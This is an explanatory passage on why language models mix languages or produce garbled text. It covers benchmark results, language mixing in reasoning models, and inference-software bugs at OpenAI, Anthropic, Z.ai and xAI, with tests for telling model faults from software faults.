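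Their Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of the prompts, a user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same one. In the other 4,500, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. The main measure is strict, since a response passes only if every line is in the right language:

line-level pass rate = responses with no line in a wrong language / all responses

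When the answer should have been in the language of the prompt, GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time, Llama 3.1 99.0% and the earlier Llama 3 46.0%. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, GPT-4o passed 92.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 81.4% and Llama 3 30.3%. The models failed most often on long, complex requests, and even GPT-4o passed only 82.1% of those. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

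Marchisio and colleagues also compared base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. The table shows average pass rates for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese prompts.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

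The base versions of Llama nearly always stayed in the language of the prompt, as one would expect of models that continue a document. Further training made them answer in English. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that this training had used mostly English examples, and tested the idea on the base version of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere. Its pass rate across all the languages in the benchmark fell from 86.2% to 77.8% after training on English instructions alone, but rose to 98.3% when 10% of the examples were in other languages. Most of Llama's confusion therefore has a different cause from GPT-2's stray French, since Llama had learned to answer in English.

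Single foreign words are closer to GPT-2's case. The researchers examined Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine places, in five of the answers, where English appeared. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at these places and 1.61 elsewhere, so the model's predictions were unusually uncertain there. In one answer, the English word "called" was only the third most likely choice, but it had a 22% chance of being sampled from the nucleus. Nine places is a very small sample, but an experiment with temperature supports the same conclusion.

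That experiment also measured how many of the responses with every line in the right language had no stray foreign words. For six languages in non-Latin scripts, Command R scored 97.2% with greedy decoding and 86.5% at a temperature of 1. (The paper's text gives 83.5% for the second figure, but its results for the six languages average 86.5%.) Less randomness prevents most of these errors. The errors in the remaining 2.8% of responses must have another cause, because greedy decoding always picks the token the model rates most likely.

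Beam search was even better at avoiding stray words, but it did worse when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language. The share of Command R's responses to such prompts with every line in the right language fell from 74.1% with greedy decoding to 68.4% with a beam width of 10.

### Mixed languages in reasoning models

Reasoning models sometimes switch between languages in their intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which occasionally combined English and Chinese in one solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the required format, so the language of the steps made no difference to the reward.

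For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words

If 50 of the 1,000 words in a solution are in the wrong language, this reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added it to the reward for a correct answer, so a few foreign terms lower the total only slightly, and long foreign passages much more.

The company tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. Adding it kept consistency stable, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. A slight drop on one type of task in one small model is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later papers often cite the result to support that claim.

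The reward didn't solve the problem for other languages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) list language mixing as a remaining limitation in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. DeepSeek-R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. They suggest this happens because its base model learned mainly from text in those two languages.

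In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) traced when language mixing appears during training. They gave two families of models the 500 MATH500 problems in English and Chinese. The models very rarely mixed languages when prompted in English. The table shows the results for Chinese prompts.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Responses with mixing | Switches per problem |
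|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instructions and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers | 27.1% | 4.39 |

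Instruction training suppressed language mixing, and rewards for correct answers brought it back. R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, although DeepSeek had introduced the language consistency reward because R1-Zero mixed languages. Li and colleagues think this may be because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If R1-Zero's foreign words were usually only the second or third most likely, greedy decoding would have left them out.

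Many of the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview had a recognisable purpose. The model used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and for "undefined", which takes one token where the Chinese equivalents take two. It also wrote "wait" or "Final Answer" in English in otherwise Chinese solutions. Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem. Most switches were short. The model changed language about every 217 tokens, but only 4.3% of its tokens were in the other language, so the average passage in that language was probably very roughly 20 tokens long.

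Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that harder problems lead to more language mixing. This held across a wide range of models and languages, for logic puzzles as well as school and university subjects. Part of the reason may be that solutions to hard problems are longer and so offer more chances to switch. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found that switches per token also rose slightly in longer solutions.

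### Whether mixing helps

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages improves reasoning by blocking all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese prompts. The model's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination.

The drop on MATH500 doesn't prove that switching is useful, because blocking could cause errors of its own by forcing the model to take another token where it would have chosen English. The Gaokao result shows that blocking isn't always harmful, though. Li and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the model was better at Gaokao problems in Chinese but still habitually switched to English. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

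Wang and colleagues controlled the script instead of individual words. They made three models reason about logic puzzles in a single script, such as Latin or Chinese, but let them give the final answer in any script. The models solved more of the Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles when they reasoned in Latin or Chinese script, and did worst when they had to reason in the script of the question. For Hindi, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted models. Allowing both Latin and Chinese was no better than allowing one, so the benefit came from using a language the model knew well, not from switching between languages.

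Mixing languages deliberately can still help a model reason. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training models on solutions written mostly in English, with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. In most cases, these models did better than models that reasoned in only one of the two languages. Reasoning was stronger in English, while the Korean terms kept the solution close to the wording of the question.

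The evidence on unplanned mixing is weaker. *x1* (2026) reports that responses in which mixing increased had a higher net benefit than those in which it decreased, but the benefit was only 0.26%. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covers a much wider range of models and languages. In its first collection of solutions, how often a model switched languages was not significantly associated with correct answers. In a larger set of more than 80,000, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and solutions written mainly in English were more often correct.

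In both collections, answers were more likely to be correct when the foreign words had the right meaning. In the first, how natural the mixture sounded made no significant difference. Solutions to Burmese questions, for example, read smoothly but often used the wrong terms. These are correlations, and a model that understands a problem poorly may both choose the wrong words and get the answer wrong. Lin and Jurgens therefore also trained models further on several tasks. Translation exercises most consistently moved the models towards the kinds of mixing associated with correct answers, especially in languages with little training text.

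## The same symptoms from software faults in chatbots

Software errors can make a chatbot that normally writes well show many of GPT-2's symptoms, including nonsense and foreign words, even when nothing is wrong with its model. The trained model is a set of parameters, and separate software, called an inference engine, loads them, computes the probabilities and picks each token. The errors occur in this software.

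In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 929 bugs that users had reported in five popular engines. In 102 cases, the engine produced unexpected tokens. Garbled characters accounted for 36% of these and meaningless text for 20%, while 13 cases involved repetition. Because the figures cover only bugs that people noticed and reported on public trackers, they don't measure how often each fault occurs.

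### ChatGPT in February 2024

On the evening of 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of what Gizmodo called "wild, nonsensical answers". OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. US Eastern Time, and ChatGPT was back to normal the next day. According to OpenAI's status page, the recovery came about seven and a half hours after that notice, but Gizmodo reported a recovery time nine hours later than the status page's.

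OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that an "optimization to the user experience" introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose "slightly wrong numbers", which produced word sequences that made no sense. The technical cause was in the inference kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor (GPU). They gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

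A slightly wrong token number can give a completely wrong word, because neighbouring numbers don't have related meanings. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, 262 stands for "the" and 263 for the fragment "er". But OpenAI may have simplified its explanation, and the kernels may instead have computed wrong scores for the tokens. The company didn't say which operation failed, what the optimisation was, or how many conversations went wrong.

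### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives a much fuller account of a similar episode, in which three separate faults overlapped in late summer 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of processor, including Google's TPUs. The table is based on the postmortem.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
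| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not stated |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not stated |
| Faulty shortlist of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not stated |

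The percentages apply only to the routing error, which sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error made answers worse, but Anthropic doesn't link it to foreign characters.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, which corrupted some of the output. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared. Some users who asked a question in English could have seen "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. For Opus 4.1, the trouble lasted 56.5 hours, according to a status notice that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

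The history of the faulty shortlist went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable.

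Rounding alone can make a token vanish. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4000, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step takes the rounded value as the maximum, and another looks for a token whose unrounded probability reaches it, no token qualifies. (This is a simplified example, not Anthropic's code.)

Anthropic worked around the problem, then removed the workaround when it rewrote the code in August 2025. This exposed a different bug in the compiler. The software used a faster, approximate version of top-k, which should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact version, which is slightly less efficient.

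### From one wrong number to a page of nonsense

Suppose a model gives "is" a 90% chance of coming next in an English answer and a Thai token a one-in-a-million chance. If a fault adds 14 to the Thai token's raw score, the token's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and its probability rises to about 55%. Adding 7 instead would raise its probability to only about 0.1%. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the real errors.

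Truncation can't remove the Thai token because it ranks tokens by the corrupted values. Anthropic typically used a nucleus threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which normally excludes almost the whole tail, but the corrupted values put this token at the top of the list.

Losing the most probable token can have a similar effect, especially when the model is confident. If "found" disappeared from the whale example, the software would probably pick "taken" or "seen", and no reader would notice. But after "the United States of", "America" might have a probability of 99.5%. If the software loses that token and rescales the others, their combined probability rises from 0.5% to 100%, so the next word is certain to be a bad one.

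After a software fault produces a wrong token, the model has to continue from it, as GPT-2 did, even if the software then works perfectly. A stray Thai greeting therefore makes further Thai text more likely. But modern chat models often return to the subject. Anthropic notes that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

The effect therefore depends heavily on how often the fault occurs. If it affects one token in 1,000, about 39% of 500-token answers will contain a bad token, usually only one. If it affects one in five, the model produces an average of four good tokens between errors, and almost every sentence contains an error. A lone Thai greeting looks like the result of a rare fault, and ChatGPT's nonsense looks like the result of a frequent one, but neither company published an error rate per token.

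GPT-2's odd output, such as "umidauda", came from poor probabilities produced by its parameters, not from a software fault. Any working computer would calculate nearly the same probabilities. Anthropic could fix Claude's corrupted output by undoing a change to its servers because Claude's parameters were sound, but fixing GPT-2's output required a different decoding rule, more training or a larger model.

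### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers check some output by hand, and then tries the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude recovered well from errors. For example, a stray Thai word in a mathematics solution may not change the final answer, and many benchmarks score only that answer.

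User complaints were hard to interpret too. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. On 29 August, complaints jumped after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. Willison adds that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which probably made the real ones harder to spot.

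Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, since a fault such as the routing error can't appear on a separate test server.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Users of GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during long programming tasks. traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the company's report on the problem to 30 April. According to a summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers couldn't reproduce the errors in their ordinary test environment. When they simulated the live system under heavy load, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 produced errors.

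The main fault was in the engine's memory. An engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Z.ai's system sometimes reused part of this cache while data from an old request could still be written to it. The model then continued from a damaged record of the text, so the probabilities it produced were wrong even if the token selection worked correctly.

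Z.ai found a warning sign of garbled text and loops in speculative decoding, which it already used to save time. A quick method drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts those that match its own predictions. Garbled text is hard to draft, so the model accepts few tokens at a time, while a loop is so predictable that it accepts nearly all of them. The company now stops a response if the average accepted run is below 1.4 tokens once the text is longer than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. The upper limit might also stop some good text, such as a long, regular list.

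Z.ai also changed the engine to wait for old data to finish arriving before reusing the memory. The summary reports that errors fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rate of 3 to 5 in 10,000 (0.03% to 0.05%), so they are better evidence that the fix helped than of how common the errors were.

When one user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a PDF, it replied with several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) says such reports began on 19 August and came from users of Grok Lite, with none from Grok accounts on the social network X. Grok gave another user source links that led to sites about reinforcement learning research, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*.

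The American Bazaar presents the phrase "rare temporary generation glitch" as a company statement, but Gizmodo attributes it to the official Grok account and points out that a chatbot is a poor judge of why it is malfunctioning. No technical explanation followed. The problem started suddenly, which makes a software fault likely, though a faulty new version of the model could also explain it.

In another case from 2026, the fault was outside both the model and the inference engine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, deletes old reasoning when a user returns to a session after more than an hour. After a change on 26 March, a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Claude repeated itself because its earlier reasoning was missing from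 its input, not because it was stuck in a loop. Anthropic's own account, which has the same title, confirms that its inference software was unaffected.

### Tests that separate the causes

An observer who sees only the bad text can rarely tell whether the model or the software failed. Four comparisons can help.

| Test | If the model is at fault | If the software is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model and prompt on other hardware | The same kind of failure returns | The text is usually normal |
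| Recalculate the token probabilities on a trusted system | They match the original ones | They differ, or the chosen tokens don't fit them |
| Change the decoding rule | More randomness reduces loops, and less reduces odd words | The nonsense may remain or change unpredictably |
| Compare model versions and dates | The failure belongs to one version from its release | It starts on a particular day and may affect several versions |

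Changing the hardware helped Anthropic's engineers isolate a compiler bug. They reduced it to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. But the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A normal result on the second attempt therefore doesn't rule out a software fault. If 4 in 10,000 requests fail, 1,000 attempts have only a 33% chance of producing at least one failure, and about 7,500 are needed for a 95% chance.

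A model can produce different text on two machines without a software fault. The processors may round numbers slightly differently, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, greedy decoding can choose one on the first machine and the other on the second. Both texts may be good. Of the 102 cases with unexpected tokens that Liu and colleagues examined, 17% involved output that differed between environments with randomness turned off. It is much better evidence of a fault if, over many attempts, one machine produces nonsense while the other produces sensible text.

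The probabilities are the most informative, provided the engine recorded them when it wrote the text. If the Thai token's recorded probability is 55% but a trusted calculation puts it at one in a million, the engine computed the probabilities wrongly. If both are one in a million, the engine may have selected the wrong token, or the draw may have been unlucky. If truncation excluded the token and it appeared anyway, the selection step must have failed. With pure sampling, an observer would have to count how often such tokens appear over a large amount of text to tell a fault from bad luck.

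Recalculating can't reveal every software fault. If the Claude Code bug has removed part of the input, both calculations will produce matching probabilities for the wrong text, so the observer also needs to check that the model received the whole conversation.

Changing the decoding rule is the easiest test to misread. A temperature of zero should stop a model from choosing improbable words, yet Anthropic first saw its software drop the most probable token at that setting. A higher temperature can also end a loop that a software error started. Starting a new conversation is safer than adding to the old one, since the model would otherwise continue from its own nonsense. Some Grok users still got gibberish after refreshing the page, but that doesn't show the cause, because refreshing may have kept the earlier text.

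Anyone can run all four tests on GPT-2, because its parameters are public. Users of commercial chatbots often can't see the probabilities or change the decoding rule, so they mostly have to compare dates, versions and platforms. In Claude's case, this comparison would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers, because three models began to produce corrupted output on the same day but worked normally through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The absence of reports from Grok on X is harder to interpret, because Grok Lite may use a different model.
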